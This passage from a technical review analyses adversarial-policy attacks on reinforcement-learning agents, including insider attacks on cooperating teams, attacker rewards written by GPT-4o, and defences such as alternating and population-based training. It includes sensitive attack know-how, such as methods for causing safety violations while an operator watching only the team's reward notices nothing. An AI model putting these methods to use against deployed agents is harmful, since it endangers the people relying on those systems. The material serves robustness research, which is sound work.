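where n is the number of actions the victim can choose from and KL measures the difference between two distributions. Raising the entropy pulls the victim towards choosing all its actions equally often. They replaced the uniform distribution with a target action that should harm the team, and KL with a simpler distance.

### A second learner that picks the targets

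A second reinforcement learning agent, which Li and colleagues call the targeted adversarial oracle, proposes a target action for each victim at every step. It uses the full state of the game and trains with PPO on the task reward r. It takes no part in the game, and the attacker needs it only during training.

A surrogate model, trained on recorded play, predicts how each victim will respond to each action the attacker might take. Averaging over the attacker's policy gives pᵢ, the predicted probability that victim i will take its target action next. In games with a fixed list of actions, the distance AMI uses works out to

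I = −2 × Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

and the attacker's full reward at each step is

r + λI

where λ sets the strength of the influence term. Suppose there are two victims, with target probabilities of 20% and 60%. Then I = −2 × (0.8 + 0.4) = −2.4. If the attacker reaches a position in which the first victim's probability is 70%, I rises to −1.4. With λ = 0.1, that is worth 0.1 points per step, even if the team suffers its losses much later. For robot joints, which can take any value in a range, the influence is the predicted probability density at the target.

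Wu and colleagues' attack may change a victim's action a lot without doing any harm. This design avoids that problem if the second learner finds harmful targets, but the published equations don't show how it could. A target has no effect on the game in which the second learner proposes it, because the attacker's policy stays the same until the next update. The current target is also missing from the right-hand side of the rule for updating the second learner's value estimates, so every target in a given situation ends up with the same value. Li and colleagues prove that these estimates converge in games with finitely many states, but convergence doesn't help the second learner choose between targets that all have the same value. The targets they observed in StarCraft were sensible, so their program may do something that isn't in the equations.

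The averaging in pᵢ also makes the influence term at a given step the same whichever action the attacker takes, apart from any change in the target. PPO can therefore use the term only to credit earlier actions for bringing the victims into a position where they are easy to steer.

### Results in simulation and on physical robots

Six of the simulated tasks were StarCraft battles, and six involved running robots whose joints were controlled by different agents. Li and colleagues compared AMI with the plain attack, the attacks of Wu and colleagues and of Guo and colleagues, and an earlier attack on teams, which they adapted to control an agent's actions. They trained each attacker with five random seeds.

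AMI came first in 10 of the 12 tasks. The researchers tuned λ, choosing from three values in StarCraft and four in the robot tasks, which may have given AMI an advantage but is unlikely to explain the result. If AMI had four attempts at each task, each of its four rivals had one, and all five methods were equally good, AMI would come first half the time. It would have only about a 2% chance of winning 10 or more of the 12 tasks.

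For the physical test, they trained the policies in a simulator and copied them to ten e-puck2 robots, small wheeled machines that had to gather in an indoor arena. They ran ten trials with each attack. AMI's average reward was 5.43 higher than the best other attack's, and its advantage over every other attack was statistically significant at the 5% level. With the other attacks, the attacker drove away and the nine victims gathered as usual, but with AMI, one victim joined the attacker instead of the group.

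An attacker that deserts earns some reward without influencing anyone, because r includes its own distance from the others. One deserter separates nine pairs of robots, while two deserters that stay together separate 16. The extra seven pairs result from the attacker's influence, but eight of the nine victims still completed their task.

### Delayed arrival and scattered fire

Li and colleagues looked at how the nine victims lost a StarCraft battle of ten marines against eleven. At the start, some victims went north while the others advanced directly east. The first group to arrive faced the whole enemy army while the rest were still out of range. After the first group died, the enemy concentrated its fire on the second.

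The victims also stopped concentrating their fire. It takes eight shots to kill a marine, so nine marines that shoot at the same enemy kill it in one volley. If they shoot at nine different enemies, no enemy dies until the eighth volley, and the whole enemy army keeps shooting back until then.

The second learner's targets fit both patterns. Early in the battle, it proposed that two victims move north and that a third go back west or wait. Later it proposed a different enemy for each victim. The learner settled on specific actions for two victims that the attacker could easily influence. For the third, it spread its proposals over several actions, which mainly discourages the victim from choosing its best one. These observations come from a single type of battle and do not show how often the attacker caused the victims to follow a target.

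### Tests of the influence measure

Ablations on one StarCraft battle and one running robot give more direct evidence. Keeping only H(v′) made the attack stronger, and so did adding harmful targets. When Li and colleagues put the conforming term back into AMI, the attack on the running robot did worse than the plain attack, which has no influence reward. They also tested ordinary mutual information as the bonus, at four strengths. It often did worse than the plain attack, and the results got worse as the bonus grew. This supports the argument that two-way influence teaches an attacker to fit in.

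The best bonus strength λ was 0.1 in the StarCraft battle and 1 on the running robot, and larger values did worse. A large bonus can destabilize the critic and makes the attacker depend more on the surrogate's errors. The choice of distance mattered much less than λ.

### Influence or a missing teammate

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) object in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* that AMI's victims may fail simply because they have lost an ally. In their experiments, making one team member act at random severely increased failures. They also note that an attacker would first have to infiltrate the team or hack one of its members.

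The comparison with the plain attack partly addresses the first point. Every attack in these experiments removes the same teammate, so AMI's advantage must come from what the attacker does in that teammate's place. But the comparison doesn't measure how much of the total damage comes from influence. To measure that, an engineer would need the baselines that Chen and colleagues used for CuDA2, in which the traitor stands still or acts at random.

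A team member can often ruin a task in ways no teammate could prevent, which Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. In their example of a small cooperative game, one of the attacker's actions gives the victim −1 whatever the victim does. An attacker trained on the reversed reward always chooses that action, so it finds no flaw in the victim's policy. AMI's influence term works against this because it gives the attacker more reward when the victims themselves act badly, but the task reward r still encourages sabotage.

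### An attacker that sees only part of the game

AMI needs the full state of the game during training. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers that never have it. These attackers form their own team and compete against the victims' team instead of joining it. In the main test, the attackers control one to four prey, and the victims are two or three slower predators that chase them. The victims see everything, but the attackers' view is limited in one of three ways: each predator may be hidden at random, when it is out of range, or when it is inside a forest.

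An attacker with a limited view may need to act very differently when it sees three victims than when it sees none. SUB-PLAY therefore divides the game into subgames by the number of victims in view. With N victims there are N + 1 subgames, and each attacker learns a separate policy for every subgame. During play, it counts the victims it can see and switches to the matching policy.

The division leaves some policies with very little experience. In one setting with three predators, an attacker saw none of them in 4% of steps, one in 8%, two in 24% and all three in 65%. SUB-PLAY makes up for this by copying experience between subgames. A step recorded with j victims in view also enters the memory for k victims with probability

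(0.5 − f_k + σ)^(|j − k| / √K)

where f_k is the share of steps with k victims in view, σ is the standard deviation of these shares and K is the number of subgames. If f_k is above 0.5, the expression in the first brackets is just σ, and any result above 1 counts as 1. The rule favours subgames that rarely occur and steps from similar subgames. With the shares above, a step with all three predators in view enters the memory for none with a probability of about 59%. In the other direction, the probability is only about 12%.

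These shares can change during training, because an attacker's own movements affect what it sees. When predators could be out of range, the share of steps with none in view rose from 3% to 14% as the attackers learned. Ma and colleagues therefore used a running average of the shares, both in that setting and when a forest blocked the view. SUB-PLAY also tests each policy during training and keeps the best version.

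### What dividing the game gained

Ma and colleagues measured the victims' performance by combining the share of episodes in which the predators caught the prey with the number of collisions. The baseline is the victims' performance against prey that follow a simple movement rule. SUB-PLAY's gain is how much further it reduced performance than the plain attack did, as a percentage of the plain attack's reduction. The middle column below is calculated from the other two and is approximate.

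| Limit on the attackers' view | Victims' performance against SUB-PLAY, as share of baseline | Against the plain attack | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators hidden at random | 52% | about 64% | 32.22% |
| Limited range | 56% | about 65% | 27.16% |
| Forest | 59% | about 73% | 50.22% |

The 50% gain thus amounts to about 14 percentage points of the victims' baseline performance. SUB-PLAY beat the plain attack and ordinary self-play in nearly every setting, though both test games are simple two-dimensional chases.

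With two prey, three predators and a 25% chance that a predator was hidden, dividing the game into subgames did not strengthen the attack by itself. The victims caught the prey in 78% of episodes against the plain attack and in 83% against attackers that used subgames alone. Sharing experience reduced the figure to 62%, and also keeping the best versions reduced it to 58%. In the forest, keeping the best versions helped the attack more than sharing did. The ablation includes no plain attack that keeps its best version, so some of SUB-PLAY's advantage may come from a step that any attack could use.

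Some attackers did well without seeing the predators at all. The prey typically fled to the edge of the map at full speed, which takes little information, but they had learned more than a generally good way to escape. In the setting with a 25% chance of hidden predators, SUB-PLAY reduced the trained predators' catch rate from 90% to 58%. Predators that followed hand-written rules caught SUB-PLAY's prey in 31% of episodes, compared with 26% for prey that used the simple movement rule.

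SUB-PLAY needs no extra games, but training took 1.7 to 2 times as long as for the plain attack, or about 2.4% of the victims' training time. Using fewer subgames shortens training. With a limited range, the catch rate was 74% with one subgame, 64% with two, 61% with three and 59% with four. Two subgames gave most of the benefit and took about 28% longer to train than one.

### Newer attacks on cooperating teams

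Several attacks from 2025 and 2026 also exploit the way teammates react to each other, but they need a different kind of access than AMI does. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes an attacker that can overwrite the victims' actions and uses the team's value function to choose harmful ones. The attacker makes one agent take a bad action, estimates which teammates would change their behaviour most in response, and overwrites those teammates' actions for the next three steps. Across six StarCraft battles, the victims won 98.7% of the time without an attack, 69.6% under an earlier attack on one agent at a time, and 39.4% under Wolfpack.

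Part of that difference may arise because Wolfpack attacks several agents at once and so overwrites more actions. But attacking the agents nearest to the first target did less damage than attacking those most likely to respond, so the teammates who respond seem to be a real weak point.

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) calls such responses cooperative resistance. Its attacker works out which actions by a few compromised agents would do the most damage even after the other agents compensate as well as they can. It then slightly changes what the compromised agents observe so that they take those actions. The attacker aims to cause safety violations while the team's reward stays normal, so an operator who monitors only the reward may not notice. AMI's attacker, by contrast, tries to make the team fail at its task.

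Andam and colleagues train a network to predict each agent's observations from those of its teammates, then alter the observations so that the predictions fail. This requires neither the victims' actions nor a surrogate of their policies, and observations from as few as 1,000 steps can be enough. In their example, each marine in a battle perceives a different enemy as the weakest, which would produce the same scattered fire as AMI. The attack needs less training because the attacker is able to tamper with what the victims observe, which AMI's attacker cannot do.

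| Attack | What the attacker controls | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| AMI | One team member | Full state and victims' actions, during training |
| Wolfpack | Actions of several victims | The team's value function |
| Zhu and colleagues | Observations of a few victims | Full state and the victims' networks |
| Andam and colleagues | Observations of the victims | The victims' observations |

AMI is still the closest match to a malicious insider who has to act within the rules of the game, a threat researchers continue to study. In *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026), for example, unknown team members see the team's planned actions and may replace their own. The team has to learn a policy that works despite these attacks, without ever finding out who the attackers are.

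AMI's results may also understate what an insider could do, because Li and colleagues always replaced the first agent. In *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) look for the members whose corruption would do the most harm. Checking every combination is impossible in a large team, since there are more than 10¹³⁹ ways to choose 100 agents out of 1,000. Their method uses records of normal play to estimate how much damage a group could do. It picks the members one at a time and trains adversarial policies only for the group it has chosen. In 17 of 18 tasks, the groups it chose did more damage than those chosen by rival methods.

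## When the victim's loss is the wrong target or cannot be observed

AMI's attacker had no access to its victims' reward, so it trained on a substitute. Even an attacker with access to the victim's reward may do badly if it trains only on the negative of that reward. In a full game of StarCraft II, for example, the reversed reward gives an attacker no credit for the preparation it needs before it can harm its opponent.

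Guo and colleagues added the attacker's own reward to the reversed one. Peng and colleagues assumed the victim's reward was unknown and rewarded the attacker for signs that the victim was failing. Jiang and colleagues had a language model write the attacker's reward. Such rewards can give the attacker feedback much sooner, but the attacker can also earn them without making the victim fail.

### Raising the attacker's return and lowering the victim's

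Guo and colleagues point out that most real games are not zero-sum, so an attacker can raise its own return without lowering the victim's. Designers often give both players the same reward for a draw, or add rewards for standing up, moving correctly or collecting resources. Their attacker therefore maximizes

J = V_att(s) − V_vic(s)

where V_att and V_vic are the returns the attacker and the victim can expect from state s. The attacker needs the victim's reward at every step, but not its observations or its network. With the victim frozen, the attacker can train a second critic to predict the victim's return from the attacker's own observations.

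The attacker then scores each action by A_att − A_vic, the action's advantage for the attacker minus its advantage for the victim. If an action raises the attacker's expected return by 2 and the victim's by 3, its score is −1, and training makes it less likely.

To keep updates from making J worse, Guo and colleagues derived a surrogate function, a stand-in for J that is easier to maximize. For an old attacker policy π and a new one π′, the new value of J is at least

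J_old + Σₛ ρ(s) Σₐ π′(a | s) × [A_att(s, a) − A_vic(s, a)] − (C₁ + C₂) × maxₛ KL(π(· | s), π′(· | s))

where ρ(s) is the discounted frequency with which the old policy visits state s. If π′ equals π, the whole expression equals J_old. The policy that maximizes the expression therefore cannot have a lower J than the old one.

This guarantee requires exact advantages and a limit on how much the policy changes in every state, however rare. The limit is severe because the penalty constants C₁ and C₂ are large. C₂ is 4γ × max|A_vic| / (1 − γ)², and C₁ has the same form for the attacker. When γ = 0.99 and the largest absolute advantage is 1, each constant is 39,600. The published formula mistakenly uses C₁ − C₂ instead of C₁ + C₂, which would remove the penalty in a zero-sum game.

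The guarantee also covers only the difference between the two returns. The victim's return can rise during training, provided the attacker's rises more.

In practice, Guo and colleagues replaced the penalty with PPO's limit on each update, applied separately to the two advantages. The published formula limits the victim's part on the wrong side. If an action with a probability of 10% hurts the victim, PPO would normally give no further credit for raising that probability above 12%, but the victim's part of the formula still gives credit for raising it to 15% or 50%. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the algorithm they describe.

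The surrogate still seems to help. An attacker trained instead by subtracting a network's raw estimate of the victim's return did worse than the plain attack in four of five games.

### Why the two methods agree in a zero-sum game

The objectives differ in the sumo games, where each wrestler gets 1,000 points for a win and −1,000 for a loss or a draw. The table applies these rewards to made-up results for three strategies, with the strategy each attacker would choose in bold.

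| Strategy | Wins | Draws | Losses | Own reward | Reversed reward | Own reward minus victim's | Own reward if draws paid 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tackle | 40% | 10% | 50% | **−200** | 0 | −200 | −100 |
| Circle at a distance | 20% | 70% | 10% | −600 | +800 | **+200** | **+100** |
| Jump to the ground | 0% | 100% | 0% | −1,000 | **+1,000** | 0 | 0 |

An attacker that maximizes its own reward tackles, because tackling wins most often. An attacker trained on the victim's reversed reward jumps to the ground, because it never loses that way. The combined objective favors circling, which has the largest margin of wins over losses.

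If draws gave no reward, the game would be zero-sum. The reversed reward would equal the attacker's own reward, and the combined objective would be twice that. Doubling every value doesn't change the ranking, so all three attackers would circle. In effect, Guo and colleagues' objective turns any game into a zero-sum one, in which each player's payoff is its own reward minus the other's.

In Sumo Ants, Guo and colleagues' attacker drew games rather than winning them, by jumping to the ground before the two ants touched. It avoided defeat in about 88% of games, about 37 percentage points more than the plain attack. This strategy exploits a flaw in the rules and would have worked against almost any opponent. When they hid the attacker from the victim, the result barely changed.

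### Results in the robot games and StarCraft II

Guo and colleagues trained each attacker six times. The table gives the highest average win rate during training.

| Game | Plain attack | Combined objective |
|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 70% | 80% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 73% |
| Sumo Humans | 36% | 51% |
| StarCraft II | 31% | 98% |

The new method took about 1.4 times as long to run, mainly because of the extra critic. The StarCraft victim was an agent the researchers had trained on a small map, and it beat all seven of the game's built-in opponents more than 94% of the time.

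Most of the gain in StarCraft came from a poor choice of reward for the plain attack. That attacker received the game's extra rewards for kills and resources, which it could collect without hurting the victim much. In another test, Guo and colleagues removed these rewards and rewarded only the result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss). The plain attack then also won 98% of games. The combined objective's remaining advantage was speed. With the extra rewards, it converged in 0.8 million training iterations, compared with 1.6 million without them.

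A reviewer, whose comment appears in the supplement, argued that the right baseline was an attacker trained on the negative of the victim's reward, because Gleave and colleagues had meant their attacker to oppose the victim, not to serve its own interests. Guo and colleagues also ran this test. In the sumo games, the reversed reward kept the victim from winning about as well as the combined objective, or better. In StarCraft, an attacker trained this way never won or drew a game. The players start in opposite corners of the map, and by the time the attacker found the victim's base, the victim usually had an army strong enough to defend it.

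The successful StarCraft attacker may simply be a good player. It still beat the victim in 76% of games when the victim couldn't see it, and it avoided defeat in 92% of games against another agent it had not trained against. An engineer could learn from this attack that the victim can be beaten, but would learn less about specific flaws in its policy.

### When the attacker does not know the victim's reward

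Guo and colleagues argue that an attacker can usually work out the victim's reward from game events such as kills and wins. But Zheng and colleagues note that a deployed victim runs only its policy network, so its owner need not release the training reward.

Guo and colleagues suggest training the attacker against a stand-in victim whose rewards are visible, then using it against the real one. Their test with a second agent gives an idea of how much less effective the attacker may be after the switch. In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker avoided defeat in 89% of games against the victim it trained on, but in only 60% against the other agent.

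An attacker can also infer the reward from the victim's behaviour. *Learning to Attack* (2026) does this with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain an agent's choices. Its victim makes a series of separate decisions, and the attacker alters the information used for each one. The accuracy guarantee assumes that some setting of the attacker's model reproduces the victim's policy exactly, and the number of recorded decisions required grows in proportion to the number of model parameters. If the victim often makes the same mistake, the inferred reward may be high for that mistake, which is a weakness when the goal is to find flaws.

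### Neutral agents and paths to failure

Peng and colleagues (2025) studied attackers with no stake in the victims' task. In their StarCraft battles, the attackers control neutral units on the map while the victims fight an army run by the game. In their traffic simulations, the attackers drive other cars on the same road. The attackers don't know the victims' reward and see only part of the scene, but they learn at the end of each episode whether the victims succeeded.

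The basic idea is to list the ways the victim's task can go wrong and to reward progress along each of them:

R = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R₁ might measure damage to the victims and R₂ how far behind schedule they are. For a self-driving car, Peng and colleagues list collisions, failing to arrive in time and driving against traffic. They set the weights W by hand for each task. If damage has a weight of 2 and delay a weight of 1, a step that causes 3 points of damage and 4 of delay earns the attacker a reward of 10.

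To compute these terms at every step, the attacker would have to see the whole scene. Peng and colleagues therefore trained an LSTM, a type of neural network that keeps a memory of earlier inputs, to estimate a reward for each step from the attackers' partial view. It minimizes

(R_end − Σₜ r̂ₜ)²

where r̂ₜ is the estimated reward at step t. R_end is 0 if the victims complete their task and a large positive number if they fail.

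This is a form of credit assignment, because it spreads the final result over the episode. Suppose R_end is 10 and an episode has four steps. The estimates 0, 7, 2 and 1 fit perfectly, and so do 1, 1, 1 and 7, because each set adds up to 10. One episode isn't enough to show which step mattered, so the network has to find patterns across many episodes, such as that victims usually lose after a neutral unit blocks their way.

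This version of the method omits the weighted paths. According to the published rules, R_end includes only the final result, with no rewards for damage or delay, so the network learns a denser form of the reversed win-or-loss signal. If its estimates always added up to R_end, they would rank the attacker's policies exactly as the final result does, apart from discounting.

The attack worked well in StarCraft and less well in traffic:

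| Task | Victims' success without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| One large walker against 30 small enemies | 100% | 10% |
| Eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Mixed army of ten against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Three cars on a highway | 100% | 12% |
| One car at an intersection | 72% | 28% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that the attack reduces success to at most 10% in every task, but they report higher rates for the two driving tasks. In StarCraft, the victims had trained among neutral units that moved at random, so the presence of extra units is unlikely to explain the losses.

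The estimated reward reduced the victims' success by 80 percentage points in the battle of eight marines, compared with 20 for the reward used in earlier attacks. On the highway, the reductions were 90 and 25 points. In a harder battle of six units against eight, both rewards reduced it by 90 points, probably because victims that often come close to losing give any attacker enough failures to learn from.

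With two attackers in the battle of eight marines, training took 2 million episodes instead of 18 million. If each episode is a whole battle, even 2 million is about 50 times as many games as each of Gleave and colleagues' attackers played.

The driving results are harder to interpret because a collision counts as a failure and the published reward does not penalize an attacker for wrecking its own car. Three attackers could box in a single victim at an intersection and ram it, and there may be no driving policy that could prevent this. The same problem arises in cooperative games, where an attacker can sabotage the task itself.

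### Rewards written by a language model

Writing a good reward by hand takes time and knowledge of the task. Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave this job to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, in a method they call ARCS. The search for a reward works as follows:

1. GPT-4o receives a description of the game, including the meaning of each number the attacker observes, and writes four candidate reward functions as computer code.
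2. The program trains a separate attacker on each candidate and records how its win rate and the parts of its reward change.
3. GPT-4o reads these records and picks the best candidate.
4. The next prompt contains the winning code and its record, and GPT-4o writes four new candidates.

Jiang and colleagues trained 16 attackers over four rounds to choose one reward. The 32 requests to GPT-4o add little to this work. The method is meant to train each candidate only briefly, but the example prompt has a figure of 800 epochs. If an epoch is one PPO update of 2,048 steps, the search takes about 26 million steps, more than the 20 million that Gleave and colleagues used for a whole attack. If each of the eight parallel copies of the game contributes 2,048 steps to an update, the search takes about 210 million.

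After the search, Jiang and colleagues trained the final attacker on the chosen reward and then added a bonus for influencing the victim in critical states, where a mistake would be costly. They measured the two parts separately:

| Task | Plain attack | Guo and colleagues' objective | Language-model reward | With critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo Humans | 37% | 51% | 60% | 65% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 74% | 80% | 85% |
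| Kick and Defend | 68% | 80% | 87% | 91% |
| Merging onto a highway | 33% | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Leaving a highway | 28% | 41% | 51% | 55% |
| Another car cutting in | 27% | 33% | 51% | 54% |

The language-model reward beat Guo and colleagues' objective by 6 to 9 percentage points in the robot games and by 10 to 18 in traffic. But Jiang and colleagues report no baseline that received the extra training runs, and those runs might have closed some of the gap.

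The critical states raised success by 3 to 8 points whichever reward the attacker used. Jiang and colleagues also tested the selected states directly, and the results are good evidence that these states matter. They limited the selection to between 20 and 40 states and forced the victim to act at random in them. In Sumo Humans, the victim's failure rate rose from 65% to 88%. Random actions in the same number of arbitrarily chosen states raised it only to 68%. The other five tasks gave similar results.

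### What a designed reward pays for

Some attackers are trained towards a designed goal to cause a particular kind of failure. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) gives the example of an attacker rewarded for making a vehicle crash. In *RAT*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) learned the desired behaviour from human preferences, because an attack that only lowers the victim's reward may miss the behaviour that matters for safety. When the goal is any failure by the victim, however, each extra term in the reward is a guess about what leads to failure.

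The code that GPT-4o wrote shows how such a guess can go wrong. In Sumo Humans, the attacker's reward includes a potential-based bonus, γ × (score after) − (score before). Part of the score is meant to rise when the victim's body drops, but the published code uses the same victim position for both scores, so this part almost cancels out. With γ = 0.99, it gives a slightly negative reward for knocking the victim down, and the attacker has to learn the value of a knockdown from the rest of its reward, mainly the bonus for winning. The code also doesn't set the final state's score to zero, so the bonus can change which policy is best.

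The instructions also contained an assumption about how to win. In the sumo prompt, the attacker must first learn to stand, which makes sense because a fall loses the match. But the reward for You Shall Not Pass also encourages the blocker to keep its body high, although Gleave and colleagues had found that a blocker could win by lying on the ground. Rewarding height makes ordinary blocking easier to learn, but it discourages the attacker from discovering this stranger weakness in the victim.

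Even with the language model, the attacker still needed the victim's reward. All three published functions for the robot games subtract it, with a weight of 0.1 in two and 0.4 in the third. The prompt also allowed GPT-4o to query the victim's policy with altered observations, which goes beyond black-box access, though the final functions don't use this.

An engineer can write a dense reward more simply. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, the paper that also appeared as *Keep on Going*, combined Guo and colleagues' objective with an attack reward of

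c₁ × (1 if the robot falls) + c₂ × (tilt)² + c₃ × (tipping speed)² + c₄ × (vertical speed)²

The robot usually tilts before it falls, so the attacker gets credit early. But the same reward applies when the robot imitates a dance, where leaning and rising quickly may be part of a correct performance. If c₂ is too large compared with c₁, the attacker can earn a high reward by making the robot lean without making it fall.

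Peng and colleagues' estimated reward is safer in this respect, because the network's target is each episode's actual result. Errors in the estimate can still mislead an attacker, but unlike a badly chosen weight, they can be corrected with more data on wins and losses.

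## Training the victim against its attacker

The obvious way to remove a weakness in a victim is to unfreeze the victim and train it against the attacker. This generally makes the victim harder to beat, but a new attacker can often still beat it. In cooperative games, the reversed reward can produce an attacker from which the victim learns nothing.

### Two learners with opposite goals

Let J(π, α) be the victim's expected return when it follows policy π and the attacker follows policy α. Training both agents is an attempt to find

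max over π of [ min over α of J(π, α) ]

The inner minimum is the victim's return against the worst possible attacker, and the victim is trained to find the policy π that maximizes this return. An attacker trained on the reversed reward searches for the inner minimum, but that minimum changes whenever π does.

When the robot steps left 70% of the time, an attacker that drops to the floor topples it with probability 0.38. If the robot learns to step left only 40% of the time, the same drop topples it with probability 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26. The attacker's critic still predicts 0.38, and all its recorded games were played against the old version of the robot.

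PPO collects new games for each update, so a change in the victim mainly leaves PPO's critic out of date. Algorithms that learn from stored games usually need fewer samples, but here many of the stored games come to show how earlier versions of the victim reacted. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason earlier methods of this kind used only algorithms like PPO.

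### Alternating training

Zhang and colleagues (2021), whose attacker slightly alters what the victim observes, let the two agents take turns. They called this alternating training with learned adversaries, or ATLA. Each round has two parts:

1. The victim plays a batch of episodes against the frozen attacker, and PPO updates the victim.
2. The attacker plays a batch against the frozen victim and receives −rₜ at each step, and PPO updates the attacker.

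They then tested each finished victim against hundreds of attackers of six types. The table gives each victim's average reward under the most damaging attacker. The smoothness penalty is an older defence that trains the victim to act almost the same when its observation changes slightly.

| Simulated robot | Ordinary PPO | Smoothness penalty alone | Alternating training alone | Alternating training, memory and penalty |
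|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 1,076 | 976 | **1,772** |
| Two-legged walker | 1,086 | 2,908 | 2,213 | **3,239** |
| Ant | −872 | 2,511 | 33 | **3,765** |
| Half-cheetah | −660 | 3,028 | 2,170 | **4,806** |

Alternating training helped on all four robots, but on its own it did worse than the penalty on every one. (The paper's text reports that it did better on two, but the paper's table contradicts this.) Memory helps because the victim can compare an unreliable observation with earlier ones. Memory without alternating training still left the ant and the half-cheetah with negative rewards. The full combination reduced the walker's reward by 14% when nobody was attacking it.

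The second learner also has to play. According to Nakanishi and colleagues, alternating training took 10 million steps on three of these robots and 20 million on the ant, twice as many as ordinary PPO. Their own method does without a separately trained attacker and uses the victim's critic, with the sign changed, to choose the attacks. Let V(s, o) be the return the victim expects if the true state is s but it observes o. The program picks the false observation with probability proportional to

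p(o | s) × exp(−V(s, o) / c)

where p spreads its probability evenly over the allowed alterations and c sets how strongly the attack favours the damaging ones. If c is 1 and two false observations would leave the victim with 10 and 8 points, the second is e², or about 7.4, times as likely. The attack depends only on the current critic, so the program can reuse old games.

On the half-cheetah, this victim kept 3,584 points under the most damaging attack after 1 million training steps, while an ATLA victim kept 3,504 after 10 million. It needed fewer steps partly because its underlying algorithm, SAC, reuses old games. But when Nakanishi and colleagues built an alternating method on SAC, it needed 6 million steps and kept only 1,823 points. On the walker and the ant, a smoothness penalty gave a better worst case than this victim's training method.

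The shortcut works because this attacker affects the game only through the victim's next action, which the victim's critic can evaluate. An attacker with its own body also affects the game directly, so the critic would have to evaluate both players' actions.

### An attacker that learns faster than the victim

Training the attacker and victim in turns doesn't guarantee that they converge. In rock-paper-scissors, if the victim plays rock, the attacker learns to play paper. The victim then learns scissors, the attacker learns rock, and the cycle continues. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem for both alternating and simultaneous training, and proposes making the attacker learn much faster than the victim to address it.

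Suppose the victim plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A fast attacker has already switched to paper, so the victim loses half its games and wins a quarter, for an average score of −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25. The victim takes a small step away from rock and towards scissors. If scissors becomes its most common move, the attacker switches to rock before the victim has gone far. The victim therefore always moves away from its current weakness and stays close to the even mixture that no opponent can exploit.

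Liu and colleagues proved that this works for games with finitely many states. The victim's worst-case loss, averaged over training, comes within δ of the lowest possible value after a polynomial number of updates. The proof uses step sizes proportional to δ⁸ for the victim and δ⁴ for the attacker. For δ = 0.1, the attacker's steps are 10,000 times as large as the victim's, ignoring constants. The theorem assumes that each agent stores its action probabilities in a table, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

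They also tested the idea on simulated sumo robots with neural networks. The victim's score kept swinging when both agents learned at the same speed, but soon settled when the attacker learned faster. They then trained new attackers against the finished victims. These attackers did worst against victims that had trained with a faster-learning attacker, and better against victims from same-speed training or self-play.

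### Fine-tuning against one attacker

A simpler defence is to finish training the attacker, freeze it, and then continue training the victim against it. Gleave and colleagues tried this with the runner in You Shall Not Pass. The attacker's win rate fell from 86% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. In a second version, the runner trained against either the attacker or a normal blocker, chosen at random for each game. It resisted the attacker about as well and kept more of that ability, though the normal blocker won 57% of games, up from 47% before the extra training.

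When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on both fine-tuned runners, the new attackers won at least as often as the first one had. They also beat the original runner, which they had never played. The new attackers won by tripping the runner, so fine-tuning seems to have protected it against one kind of confusion but not against being physically obstructed. Defended Go programs also lost to new attackers, though they resisted the old ones.

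A victim's record against the attacker it trained with is therefore weak evidence of its robustness. Peng and colleagues report that retraining raised their victims' win rate under attack from 0% to 80% in the StarCraft battle of six units against eight. To find out whether retraining removed the weakness or only replaced it with another, they would have to train a new attacker against the retrained victims.

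### A population of attackers

Gleave and colleagues suggested training the victim against a growing pool of opponents. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) tested a simple form of this with a fixed number of opponents, n. The opponents share the same network design and reversed reward, and differ only in their random starting weights. Training alternates between updating all the opponents against the frozen victim and updating the victim against all the frozen opponents.

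Every opponent trains for as many steps as the victim, so with n opponents the total is n + 1 times the victim's training steps. Czempin and Gleave gave each opponent this much training because an earlier study had divided a fixed amount among the opponents and found that larger populations soon stopped helping. They trained five victims per setting and attacked each with three new attackers.

The first test game was Laser Tag, in which two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. Attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform a victim that had trained for 25 million steps through ordinary self-play. Other victims trained against populations of 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents. Larger populations generally made the victim harder to beat, though the results were noisy. Against a victim trained with 80 opponents, the attacker needed almost twice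 as many steps as against the self-play victim.

Training a victim and 80 opponents took 81 × 25 million, or about 2 billion, steps, but added fewer than 15 million steps to the attacker's training. Attackers that kept training up to 50 million steps beat the population-trained victims on average. Against self-play victims, attackers got worse after about 20 million steps, which Czempin and Gleave attribute to unstable training. This decline gives victims little protection, because an attacker can keep its best version.

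A small population of opponents was enough in the second game, Simple Push. The game has two landmarks, and only the defender knows which is the real target. The aggressor has to work this out from how the defender moves. Ordinary attacks failed until Czempin and Gleave added a channel that let the players send each other one of 50 meaningless signals. An ideal player would ignore the signals, but with the channel added, an attacker in the defender's role was able to exploit the aggressor. After training against only two opponents, the aggressor did about as well against a new attacker as a self-play aggressor did against its normal opponent. The whole population trained for 75 million steps, and using up to 16 opponents gave no clear further benefit.

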